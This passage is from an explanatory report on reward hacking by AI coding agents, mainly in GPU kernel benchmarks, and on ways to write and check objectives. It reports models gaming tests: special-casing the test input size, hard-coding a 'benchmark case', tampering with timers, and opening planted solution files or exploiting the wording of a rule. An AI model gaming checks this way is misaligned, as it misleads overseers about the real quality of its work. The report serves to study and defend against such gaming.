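The clearest case of gaming involved ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU has no effect on them. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had the exact size used in the test and, if so, returned the input unchanged. The evaluator recorded a 374-fold speedup, but the GPU's memory is too slow for a program that read the data to run that fast.

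For any other input size, the program ran a genuine ReLU kernel, so a test that varied only the size would have missed the shortcut. The program clearly exploits the test, whatever the model's motive. Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate because the program singles out the test's exact size. But the prompt included the code that generates the test inputs, so the model had been shown their size and range.

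The researchers ran every kernel on four sets of inputs: the original numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel had to be correct on all four. They kept the input sizes the same because fast kernels often depend on a size fixed in advance.

Some kernels failed because of ordinary mistakes. A kernel written by GPT-5.5 calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

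The baseline also needed correcting. NVIDIA GPUs since the A100 have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices faster by rounding the numbers to 19 bits. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but it was off in KernelBench's baseline. A program could therefore show a large speedup over PyTorch just by calling NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 on.

With both corrections, the average speedup achieved by the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. These averages are geometric means, so a doubling and a halving of speed cancel out. The table shows how much each correction contributed for two types of task.

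| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Standard test | With one correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (new inputs) | 0.90 |
| Short sequences | 1.67 | 0.88 (fairer baseline) | 0.85 |

The baseline accounted for almost all of the drop on sequences, which often include a matrix multiplication. The new inputs mattered more for single operations, where shortcuts are easier to find.

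The researchers also counted the tasks on which each correction made a large difference. A task counted as affected by the corrected baseline if at least one model lost half its speedup, and by the new inputs if at least one model's kernel no longer passed. The baseline alone affected 53 of the 250 tasks, the new inputs alone affected 29, both affected six, and neither affected the other 162.

The kernels can be useful even with an average speedup of 0.88. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and an engineer could keep PyTorch's version for the rest. The result also depends on the number format. When the researchers switched to 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast matrix hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on sequences. Matrix multiplication then takes up less of the total time, so combining the remaining operations into one kernel saves a larger share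 of it.

KernelBench's score also does not measure memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% raised peak memory use. Its kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of single operations but on only 36% of whole networks. Extra memory use would leave the airline less room for other customers' KV caches. A kernel could therefore lower the latency of one request and still raise the cost of serving requests during a busy period.

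The additional inputs missed some exploits. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat the corrected baseline. Both flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four of these to be real exploits. In one, Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that calculated an average error over about a billion random predictions but paired them with the wrong labels. This hardly changed the average, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3, although it would give wrong results on real data.

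Another of the four kernels is debatable. It multiplies a row of numbers one after another and stops when the running product reaches zero, which is correct unless a later number is infinite or undefined. But one reviewer alone flagged eight more kernels whose incorrect mathematics happened to pass the tests, so the number of wrong kernels is higher than four.

The study covers one type of GPU, and the models had only one chance to write each kernel. Feedback would probably help them write better kernels, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it would also give them more opportunities to adapt to the tests.

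### Gallego's held-out configurations

In Gallego's searches, three models rewrote kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography, over 10 to 15 rounds each, with feedback after every attempt. Each task had one held-out configuration that the search never measured, such as a new input size or a different kind of arithmetic. A search counted as a win if its final kernel was at least 5% faster on the measured configurations. Of the 53 wins, 16 did not carry over to the held-out configuration, where the kernels gave wrong outputs or little or no speedup.

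One task was sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs. The kernel has to work for different values of a setting called the degree, d. All the measured configurations had d = 2, while the held-out one had d = 3 and used different arithmetic. In round 4, Claude Opus 4.7 added a separate, faster path for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and the search kept this change.

The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configuration (d = 2), but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one (d = 3). If the original took 100 ms in both cases, the new kernel would take 12.3 ms for d = 2 and 111 ms for d = 3. It would then be slower overall only if d = 3 made up more than about 89% of the work. But someone who chose it for proofs with d = 3, expecting the eightfold speedup, would find that they took about 11% longer than before.

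The task's instructions had forbidden hard-coding configuration values. The kernel technically complied with this rule by reading d at run time and then checking whether it was 2. When Gallego repeated the search, the winning kernel had no such check but favoured the measured cases in a different way. Its speedup was 5.3 on those cases and 0.89, a slowdown, on held-out cases.

Gallego sorts the failures into four types. The table gives an example of each.

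| Type | Example | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast on the measured cases, correct but slow elsewhere | Fourier transform by GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| B: wrong on cases the search never ran | Proof step by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong outputs |
| C: special code for a held-out case that the task disclosed | Hash function by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| D: a method that suits only the measured data | Sorting into buckets by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |

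Nine of the 16 failures were type A, two were type B and three were type D. The remaining two were benign.

Type A does not always involve a visible check, so an engineer who scans the code for special cases can miss it. In one multiplication kernel, Claude Opus 4.7 added small lookup tables to a shared routine. The tables worked well in the measured case, where each GPU thread used the routine three times. In the held-out case, each thread used it 15 times and ran out of its fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

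Type C kernels pass the held-out test, so none are among the 16 failures. The instructions for three tasks had accidentally named the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels contained special code for it. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, all the special code that depended on it disappeared. For one cryptographic kernel by GPT-5.5, the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68. Most of the other kernels passed either way, so the disclosure had hidden a real weakness in only some cases.

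### Gaming, overfitting and benign failures

Gallego counts types A, B and C as gaming because the kernel's speed or correctness depends on which configuration it is running. Type D is overfitting. In the bucket task, the kernel used a method that works well when numbers are spread evenly across the buckets, as they were in the measured data. It contained no code to recognise the test, but in the held-out data a few buckets received most of the numbers, so the GPU's threads had to wait for one another.

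Lange and colleagues saw similar overfitting in 2025. Their kernels for one normalisation step lost speed on input sizes that the search had not used, but their kernels for a more complex block of an image network kept their speed advantage.

In the benign cases, the hardware left little room for improvement. For example, a new kernel that simulates waves was 1.26 times as fast as the original on the measured grids. On the held-out grid, the original already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, so the new kernel could not be noticeably faster.

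The boundary between these groups is blurry. A language model assigned the grades, and a second model gave the same grade in 15 of 21 cases. Some disagreements were over whether a kernel without an explicit check was gaming or overfitting.

The designer's intent also matters. Zhang and colleagues accept kernels that work for only one input size, while Gallego's tasks explicitly required general code. The airline's model weights keep the same dimensions until it changes models, so kernels can safely be specific to those dimensions. The length of customers' messages and the number of simultaneous users change constantly, so a kernel that is fast for only one combination would be a poor choice.

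The failure rate is uncertain because each search was run only once, on a single chip, an Apple M1 Pro. Even if the 53 wins were independent, 16 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 20% and 44%. Most wins were genuine. On one proof task, kernels were 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the original even when the held-out test changed the underlying arithmetic. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary searches produce gaming, but not of how common gaming is elsewhere.

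### Shortcuts that stay in the search

Once a shortcut enters the best program, the search tends to keep it. Suppose the agent has reached a measured speedup of 8.14 on sumcheck and then proposes a general kernel that is four times as fast as the baseline for every value of d. The search rejects the general kernel because 4 is less than 8.14. Later versions usually contain the shortcut too, since each new proposal starts from the current best program.

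Gallego traced three searches round by round. At first, measured and held-out speeds rose and fell together. After a shortcut appeared, the measured speed kept rising while the held-out speed fell below that of the original code or the outputs became wrong. Gallego chose these searches as examples, but they are consistent with the widening gap that *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured over 100 steps.

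Shortcuts could also pass from one search to another. Sakana's original agent showed its models successful kernels from related tasks, and the company released about 30,000 kernels that other developers could use for training. A kernel that had exploited the evaluator could therefore become an example for new ones. In Vaid's experiments, one agent's accepted cheat similarly became an example for its teammates.

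Researchers who use such an archive therefore need to screen it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this for 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed the archive's supposedly correct kernels from fastest to slowest, rejecting any that gamed the test or only called PyTorch, until they found an acceptable one or ran out.

### When kernels are combined

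How much a faster kernel helps the whole system depends on its share of the running time. If that share is p and the kernel becomes s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If one kernel takes 20% of the assistant's running time and becomes four times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 1.18. Even an infinitely fast kernel would raise it only to 1.25.

*FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in complete AI models. Five agents spent a total of 6,900 hours rewriting kernels from 11 models, including language models and image generators. The researchers compared the new kernels with a strong baseline, the kernels in software that companies use, such as vLLM. They then put the winning kernels back into the models and ran real requests.

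When tested separately, kernels from four of the agents had average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x, depending on the agent and the size of the component. In complete models, no agent's average speedup exceeded 1.25x. Language models ran within 6% of their speed with the existing software.

Many kernels also stopped working when combined. Of 71 winning kernels for whole layers, 26 gave wrong results once the smaller kernels inside them were replaced with the agents' own. When the agents finished the smaller kernels first and built the layer kernels on top of them, the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80.

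Only 22 of 110 attempts to install a full set of winning kernels produced a working model. Of the kernels that the researchers had to remove for an identifiable cause, 86% conflicted with the compiler or crashed on input sizes that the separate tests had not included. Some sets passed every separate test but still ruined the output. For example, one image generator produced only textures.

These problems also changed which agent looked best. KDA runs a Claude model within a program that adds planning and review, while Claude Code is Anthropic's standard coding agent. The researchers removed kernels that broke a model before obtaining the complete-model results in the table.

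| | Claude Code | KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedup of layer kernels, tested separately | 4.74 | 3.05 |
| Complete models that ran correctly | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Average speedup of those models | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Overall score | 0.35 | 1.11 |

The overall score multiplies speedup by correctness and by the share of models that work, and gives each type of model equal weight. A search that scored these agents on individual layer kernels would have selected Claude Code, although KDA's kernels were much easier to deploy.

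The agents optimised kernels for the tests they were given, and most of these failures occurred because those tests left out the rest of the system, not because of gaming. In either case the airline would not get the speedup it expected, so it should time the complete assistant with a new kernel before installing it.

### Kernels that beat expert code

Agents can also produce large gains that hold up under broad tests. In *ASK, DON'T EQUIP*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced KernelSeek, an agent that improves an existing kernel. They tested it on attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to others, and compared the results with FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, which experts wrote for two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Expert teams usually need months to write kernels of this quality.

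On each type of GPU, the tests covered 182 scenarios, including different ways of storing the KV cache, batches of unequal lengths and low-precision numbers. KernelSeek's kernels were correct in every scenario that could run. On average, they were 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. On a set of input sizes from production systems, they were 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4.

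The evaluator compared every output with the starting kernel's output and a 32-bit reference. The agent could not finish until its kernel met a stated goal in every scenario, because otherwise it might raise the average by improving only the easy ones. In one case, a language model judging whether the agent had met the goal wrongly accepted the agent's claim to have finished, and a person overturned the decision.

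People guided KernelSeek with 162 messages during the project, while the agent made about 11,500 tool calls. They sent questions rather than code, most often asking whether a measurement was right, for example whether a gain was only noise. An earlier agent from the same group, which worked without human guidance, reached only half the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 133 steps.

Agents do not always need human guidance. Oliaro and colleagues cite AVO, a self-directed agent that beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5% after exploring more than 500 ideas in seven days.

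## Writing and checking objectives that match intent

KernelSeek's developers required it to meet its goal in every scenario, which ruled out in advance one way of gaming the objective. Engineers have several methods for writing objectives that are harder to game, and others for checking during a search whether its gains are real.

### Turning unstated wishes into limits

People can rarely list all their wishes in advance, but they usually recognise a bad result. The airline can therefore run a short trial search, read the conversations of the ten highest-scoring assistants and note everything it dislikes. Each complaint then becomes a measurement with a limit:

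maximise accuracy, subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ Lᵢ for every complaint i,

where gᵢ(x) is the measurement for assistant x, such as failed tool calls per conversation, and Lᵢ is the highest value the airline accepts. The current assistant's value is a reasonable first choice for Lᵢ.

NVIDIA researchers used a trial search in this way to build a set of 235 kernel-writing problems (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026, *SOL-ExecBench*). Before release, they ran a kernel-writing agent on every candidate problem and removed those where it got high speedups by exploiting an ambiguity in the definition.

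This method assumes that engineers can measure each fault and that a short search reveals the same faults as a long one, but a longer search may find new ones. The evaluator also has to enforce each limit, because the sumcheck kernel in Gallego's experiments satisfied the wording of a written rule while defeating its purpose. Long lists of limits also make the search more likely to reject good assistants when the tests are noisy. If an assistant meets all ten limits, but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the search will reject it about 40% of the time.

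### Learning trade-offs from choices

The airline's manager may not know how many points of accuracy a second of latency is worth, but can choose between two assistants. *Preference elicitation* is a way to infer the weights from such choices. Suppose the score is accuracy − a × latency. If the manager prefers 76% accuracy at three seconds to 70% at two seconds, a must be below 6. If the manager then prefers 72% at two seconds to 75% at three, a must be above 3. The next question can offer 4.5 points of accuracy for one extra second, and either answer will halve the remaining range.

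People sometimes contradict themselves, so a common model treats each choice as uncertain:

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is the score and β is how consistently the person chooses. This is the same curve as the Rasch model for routers. A program looks for the values of a and β that make the manager's actual choices most likely.

The method assumes that the formula has the right shape. In the earlier weighted-sum example, no weight fits a manager who prefers assistant C to both B and D. That preference suggests that the manager wants a limit of about two seconds.

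A more serious objection is that the manager's choices reveal preferences only about what the manager can see. Choices made from a table of accuracy and latency won't show that the manager also cares about Portuguese speakers. Showing the manager whole conversations would help, but a polite tone could then influence the manager, as it influences a judge model.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

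*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write an objective with particular situations in mind. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, but forgets that the robot might meet lava. On a map without lava, the robot behaves the same whether or not the objective penalises lava. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that the designer is indifferent to lava.

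Their method calculates how likely each possible set of true weights w is, given the written objective:

P(w | written objective) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand. The vector φ describes the behaviour that the written objective produces in the designer's test setting, such as how much time the robot spends on grass. If w is correct, w·φ is the value of that behaviour. Z(w) adjusts for how well other written objectives would have done, and β is how good the designer is at writing objectives. The robot then samples several likely values of w and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them.

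The airline wrote its objective with an English test in mind. That test fits equally well whether the airline cares only about English conversations or about both languages equally, and either could be its intent. The table shows each assistant's gain over the current one under both versions of the intent.

| Assistant | English success | Portuguese success | Gain if only English matters | Gain if both matter equally |
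|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 78% | 76% | 0 | 0 |
| X | 82% | 30% | +4 | −21 |
| Y | 80% | 75% | +2 | +0.5 |

The literal objective selects X, but the worst-case rule selects Y. The comparison with the current assistant matters because a worst-case rule needs a common reference point, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain. Without one, the result can depend on where each scale's zero was arbitrarily set.

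The tests used simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot's new map had 5% lava. When the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, the method reliably avoided the lava. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no signal for lava, but much less if the designer's objective relied on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain.

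The method's key assumption is that the written objective produces nearly the best behaviour in the setting the designer considered. It also assumes that the true objective, or something close to it, is among the objectives it considers. The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including "a giant pot of gold". An airline using this rule might reject an excellent new tool because it is unfamiliar. The experiments were small and used simulated designers, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each objective it considers.

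Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the method and models the designer as picking a written objective from a set. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate objective for each environment, then treats them together as evidence of a single intent. The airline could write one objective for refunds and another for a week of snowstorms, which is probably easier than finding one formula for both.

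### Stopping early

A search can also do less harm if it optimises less. One way is to stop when further gains no longer carry over. If bₖ is the best candidate after round k, and Hₖ is its score on a held-out test, then the rule is:

deploy the bₖ with the highest Hₖ.

This assumes that real performance rises before it falls, and that the held-out test can detect when it starts to fall. Both assumptions held in the three searches Gallego traced, but those searches may not be typical. Fixing the number of rounds in advance is a poor substitute, because the shortcut in the sumcheck kernel appeared as early as round 4.

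The rule uses the held-out test to choose a candidate, so the winner's curse applies here too. Engineers need a second held-out test to estimate how good the winner is.

### Quantilisation

Another way is to pick at random among the high-scoring candidates instead of taking the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2016 and called it *quantilisation*. The designer first needs a base distribution, a usually safe way of generating candidates. The designer then ranks candidates from this distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random.

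With q = 0.1, no candidate can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose exactly one of the airline's 576 assistants exploits the test, and it has the highest score. A normal search always picks it, whereas quantilisation picks at random among the top 58, so it chooses that assistant less than 2% of the time.

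The guarantee depends on the base distribution. One of the airline's eight tool sets has no booking tools, so 72 of the 576 assistants, or 12.5%, cannot change a booking. If these score highest, they fill all 58 places in the top 10%, and quantilisation is certain to pick one. The formula does not rule this out, because 12.5% divided by 0.1 is 125%. A language model that often proposes shortcuts would be an equally poor base distribution for kernels.

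The other objection is that quantilisation lowers performance. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average assistant in the top tenth scores about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 576 scores about 3.1 above it. Part of that difference is luck, but the rest is real quality that the airline would give up. Quantilisation therefore makes most sense when harmful candidates are rare, hard to recognise and very damaging.

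### Held-out tests that a search cannot anticipate

A held-out test is less useful if a language model can guess its cases. In one of Gallego's cryptography tasks, a model wrote special code for a standard hash width it had learned from public sources, so removing the width from the instructions would not have prevented this. Gallego therefore recommends testing on properties that cannot be listed in advance, such as how the input data is distributed, or whether arithmetic that never ran during the search is correct. If the test has to vary a size, it should use an unusual one. Two held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed special-case code that covered only powers of two.

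The airline could generate new conversations after the search ends, with new routes, dates and combinations of problems. This would expose an assistant that had adapted to the old conversations, but not one that failed in a way neither set could reveal.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured both kinds of error. The study gave three coding agents 154 programming-contest problems and hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were gaming, three were partial solutions that exploited patterns in the tests, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three partial solutions passed every test, visible and hidden, because the original tests covered too little.

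Held-out tests also have to measure speed. Of the nine kernels that Gallego graded as fast only on the measured cases, eight gave correct answers on the held-out case but ran slower than the original code. All eight would have passed a test that checked only correctness. A held-out speed test can produce a false alarm when the original code already runs close to the hardware's limit, so engineers should check how much improvement was possible.

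Searching the code for branches that test particular settings takes even less work. According to Gallego, one text search would have flagged every winner that used an explicit check. It would have missed the kernel whose lookup tables overfilled the GPU's fastest memory, and one whose only error was a constant off by 5 in about 8.6 billion.

### Restricting feedback

Under Gallego's bound, a guarantee needs far fewer test cases when the search returns only whether a candidate was better. The airline can restrict feedback this way by hiding individual conversations and scores from the optimiser. Engineers can restrict it further by reporting an improvement only when it is larger than the noise.

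Restricted feedback slows overfitting to a test, but does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. It also makes the search less efficient, since a language model that receives only the result that its kernel was slower cannot identify which input size caused the slowdown. A compromise is to give full feedback on one set of cases and one-bit feedback on a second set, which is used to decide which candidate to keep.

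*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split for kernels on Huawei's AI chips. Developers get 20 public cases per operation, and another 80 stay hidden. The leaderboard score combines both sets, so a kernel fitted to the public cases still gets credit for them. A developer who submits many times can also learn about the hidden cases from changes in the score.

### Fair baselines and physical speed limits

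KernelBench's weak baseline made many kernels look faster than they were. Lin and colleagues tried to avoid this by having several agents improve each original program over multiple rounds, then using the fastest valid version as the baseline. Even a good baseline becomes outdated, so *SOL-ExecBench* and *CANN Bench* allow for updates, but scores from different versions are then not directly comparable.

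*SOL-ExecBench* also compares each kernel with a physical limit, which its developers call the speed of light. The minimum time is

T_min = max(operations / peak speed of arithmetic, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

This is the calculation used earlier for one token from Llama-3.1-8B, applied to a single kernel. If T_b is the baseline's time and T is the new kernel's, then

score = (T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)).

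The table shows the scores for a minimum of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100.

| Kernel's time | Score |
|---|---|
| 200 µs | 0.25 |
| 100 µs | 0.50 |
| 60 µs | 0.83 |
| 50 µs | 1.00 |
| 40 µs | None, the result needs an investigation |

The last row is the most useful for detecting gaming. No program can do all the required work in less than the minimum time, so if one appears to, either the measurement or the limit is wrong. The limit would have exposed the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, whatever baseline the engineers had used.

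The limit also shows how much improvement is left. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch was almost uncorrelated (0.10) with how far it remained from the limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as a poor PyTorch version and still take more than ten times the minimum time.

However, a false speedup goes undetected if the reported time stays above the minimum. If the true time is 100 microseconds and tampering with the timer reduces the reading to 60, the kernel scores 0.83 and triggers no investigation. The limit can also raise a false alarm, because the calculation uses only the sizes of the inputs, not their values. A kernel that legitimately skips the zeros in a diagonal matrix can run faster than the limit.

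Other checks are therefore necessary. Runtime checks and a language model that reviewed the code together rejected 589 (14.5%) of the submissions from the team's own agents. The most common problem, in 259 submissions, was using less precise arithmetic than the task required. Another 134 altered functions such as the timer. Whether lower precision is gaming depends on the task, and the benchmark accepts it in some cases if the results stay within a tight error limit.

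### Measuring the deployed system

Timing the complete system avoids many problems with separate kernel tests. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, took 31 tasks from code changes that developers had accepted into PyTorch and two widely used programs for serving language models. Five models wrote kernels for these tasks, and the researchers put the kernels into the original software. A kernel succeeded if it met three conditions:

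- It passed the same unit tests, which check small parts of a program, as the developers' version.
- The AI model that used it did not become less accurate on a common benchmark.
- Time to first token and time per output token were no more than about 2% worse than with the developers' version.

On average, 43.23% of attempts passed all the unit tests, but only 18.71% met all three conditions. One kernel passed every unit test, but its tiny rounding differences built up over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens until the model answered fewer mathematics questions correctly. A fixed error limit for the kernel alone would not have been reliable, because the acceptable error depends on the model and the length of its answers.

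Huang and colleagues argue that this approach also prevents the main ways of gaming a kernel test. For example, a timer outside the server counts all the work, so none of it can be hidden. The argument is convincing for timer tampering, but they did not design their experiment to attack the evaluator. A kernel could still overfit to the particular requests in the test.

Whole-system tests are also less sensitive. A kernel that accounts for 2% of the running time can become twice as slow and still pass the 2% tolerance. Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers flip between right and wrong, as happens with compressed models. The airline should therefore keep the separate kernel tests.

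### How well detectors work

Some gaming passes every test but is obvious to someone who reads the code. GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software, counts a model's change as successful if the program still works and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. To catch gaming that the tests miss, Shetty and Jain (2025) added a detector that gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and a short description of what counts as gaming. The detector collects several independent verdicts and takes the majority.

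The detector judged an average of 30% of attempts to be gaming. Correctness tests had already rejected many of these, but 18% of all attempts passed the tests and were still flagged by the detector. Requiring attempts to reach a larger share of the expert's speedup reduced the rate, because many of the tricks gave only small gains.

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts corrects random mistakes. If each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. Voting does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time, as with the airline judge in Im's study, which was highly consistent but often wrong. Shetty and Jain tuned their detector by manually checking hundreds of the cases it flagged. Checking only flagged cases can reveal false alarms, but not the gaming that the detector missed.

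Gabor and colleagues found in *EvilGenie* that GPT-5 was good at detecting gaming in short contest programs. On problems with clear tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known gaming. When a few problems with faulty tests were included, it flagged 1% of honest solutions and missed 16.7% of the gaming, though people had not read most of the solutions that no detector flagged. On longer tasks, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

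### Attacking and repairing the evaluator

Engineers can also look for weaknesses before a search finds them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three leading models to pass 1,968 computer tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

The researchers then used three agents to repair the evaluators. The first tries to pass without doing the task, the second changes the evaluator to block the method that worked, and the third checks that a solution that does the task still passes. The agents repeat these steps until the first agent fails or the budget runs out. Repairs to shared code can also apply to other tasks that use it.

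The loop used a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded before and after the repairs.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, publicly known methods | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, publicly known methods | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints | 39% | 17% |

Repairs are easier to reuse on KernelBench, where all the tasks in this test share one evaluator, than on Terminal Bench, which consists of varied computer tasks. The KernelBench result is also limited because the researchers scored one fixed set of attacks against every version of the evaluator, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs, as a search that receives feedback could. The attacker inside the loop was still finding new methods when the researchers stopped it after 14 rounds.

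Repairs can also make an evaluator reject honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the third agent with a fixed reference solution to save money. The final evaluator then rejected every honest kernel tested, because the repairs had blocked a standard way of loading GPU code that the reference solution did not use. Relaxing two of the repairs restored the pass rate to 98% while still blocking the attacks.

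Some tasks cannot have a reliable evaluator in their current form. For example, one task asks the agent to erase a file securely, but secure erasure looks the same as ordinary deletion inside the test environment.

### Prompts that forbid gaming

The easiest defence is to add an instruction. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this defence by placing a folder containing the solution and the tests in each of 89 tasks. Software recorded whenever an agent accessed these files, so the study needed no judge. The table shows how often five agents did so.

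| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

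A general warning roughly halved the rate for four agents. Gemini's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 tasks per condition, the increase could be due to chance. Specific instructions worked much better, but the designer has to know about the weakness to write them, and can then usually remove the files instead.

Even a specific rule can leave a loophole. One agent was told not to read a folder's contents, but it ran the files in the folder and reasoned that the rule covered only reading.

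The figures in the first row are harder to interpret. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them. In one case, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to start again. On the other hand, Roth and colleagues recorded only access to the files they had planted, so the agents may have gamed the tasks in other ways.

### False alarms and detectors as proxies

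False alarms matter most when gaming is rare. METR found gaming in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5, or 2.3%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts contain about 23 cases of gaming. With METR's error rates, a detector would catch 19 of them and also flag 45 honest attempts, so 70% of its alarms would be false. Automatically rejecting every flagged candidate could make the airline discard its best honest assistant. A person should review the alarms, starting with those for the highest-scoring candidates, where gaming is likely to be more common.

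An evaluator that wrongly rejects honest answers may also encourage gaming. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's coding agent wrote special code for the test cases on four of these, but on only one of the other 145.

A detector becomes another proxy once a search selects candidates that pass it. Suppose it misses 16.7% of gaming, and a search proposes ten different exploits. If the misses are independent, at least one exploit has an 84% chance of getting through, and the search will keep it if it scores highest. Giving the optimiser the detector's explanations may make this worse, because they reveal which signs of gaming to avoid. In the earlier self-critique experiment, warnings did not reliably reduce gaming.

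Engineers can limit this risk by using one detector during the search and a different check at the end. Evidence that does not depend on judgement, such as a physical speed limit or a record of accessed files, is also harder for a candidate to influence than a language model's assessment.

### The support assistant's objective, rewritten

The airline's original objective was the highest accuracy within limits on latency and cost. A better objective starts from what each failure costs. If a member of staff needs $8 of working time to solve a case that the assistant could not, the search should minimise

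cost per customer = c + $8 × (1 − s),

where c is what the airline spends on the assistant per customer, and s is the share of cases it solves. An assistant that solves 72% for 20 cents costs $2.44 per customer, and one that solves 70% for 10 cents costs $2.50. Unlike a fixed accuracy requirement, this formula gives credit for every additional case solved. The airline has to measure s from the booking database, because an assistant could reduce requests for staff by making them harder to contact.

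The search may return only assistants that meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Success is no lower than the current assistant's on cases that need a change and, separately, on cases that must stay unchanged | An assistant without booking tools wins by doing nothing |
| Success in Portuguese is at most 5 points lower than now, on 600 conversations | A good average hides a small group |
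| No forbidden changes in 1,000 conversations, and no more failed tool calls than now | A polite conversation or a stable score hides errors |
| 95% of complete replies arrive within 2.7 seconds and 99% within six, with requests sent at the busiest hour's rate | Queues, long waits and lucky timings near the limit disappear from the results |
| Cancelled requests count as failures | The server improves its figures by dropping customers |
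| No single request costs more than 20 cents | An average hides repeated tool calls |
| The airline's own software sends the rating link | The assistant chooses who rates it |

The only feedback the search gets is whether an assistant improved on the best so far. Afterwards, the airline tests the top five on new conversations, then on real customers. If none meets every condition, the airline keeps its current assistant.

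These conditions reduce the earlier risks but don't remove them. Even if 1,000 conversations contain no forbidden changes, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or three in every thousand customers. With 600 Portuguese conversations per assistant, the difference in success rate between assistants has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the test can miss a small drop. If the airline's answer key is wrong, the search will favour assistants that make the same mistake.

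A language model may also behave differently with simulated customers than with real ones, much as Ofria's programs slowed down only in the test environment. The live trial reduces this risk, but it can't show how customers will feel about the airline a year later. The list also leaves out wishes that nobody has thought of. For example, it doesn't require the assistant to work with the screen readers that blind customers use.
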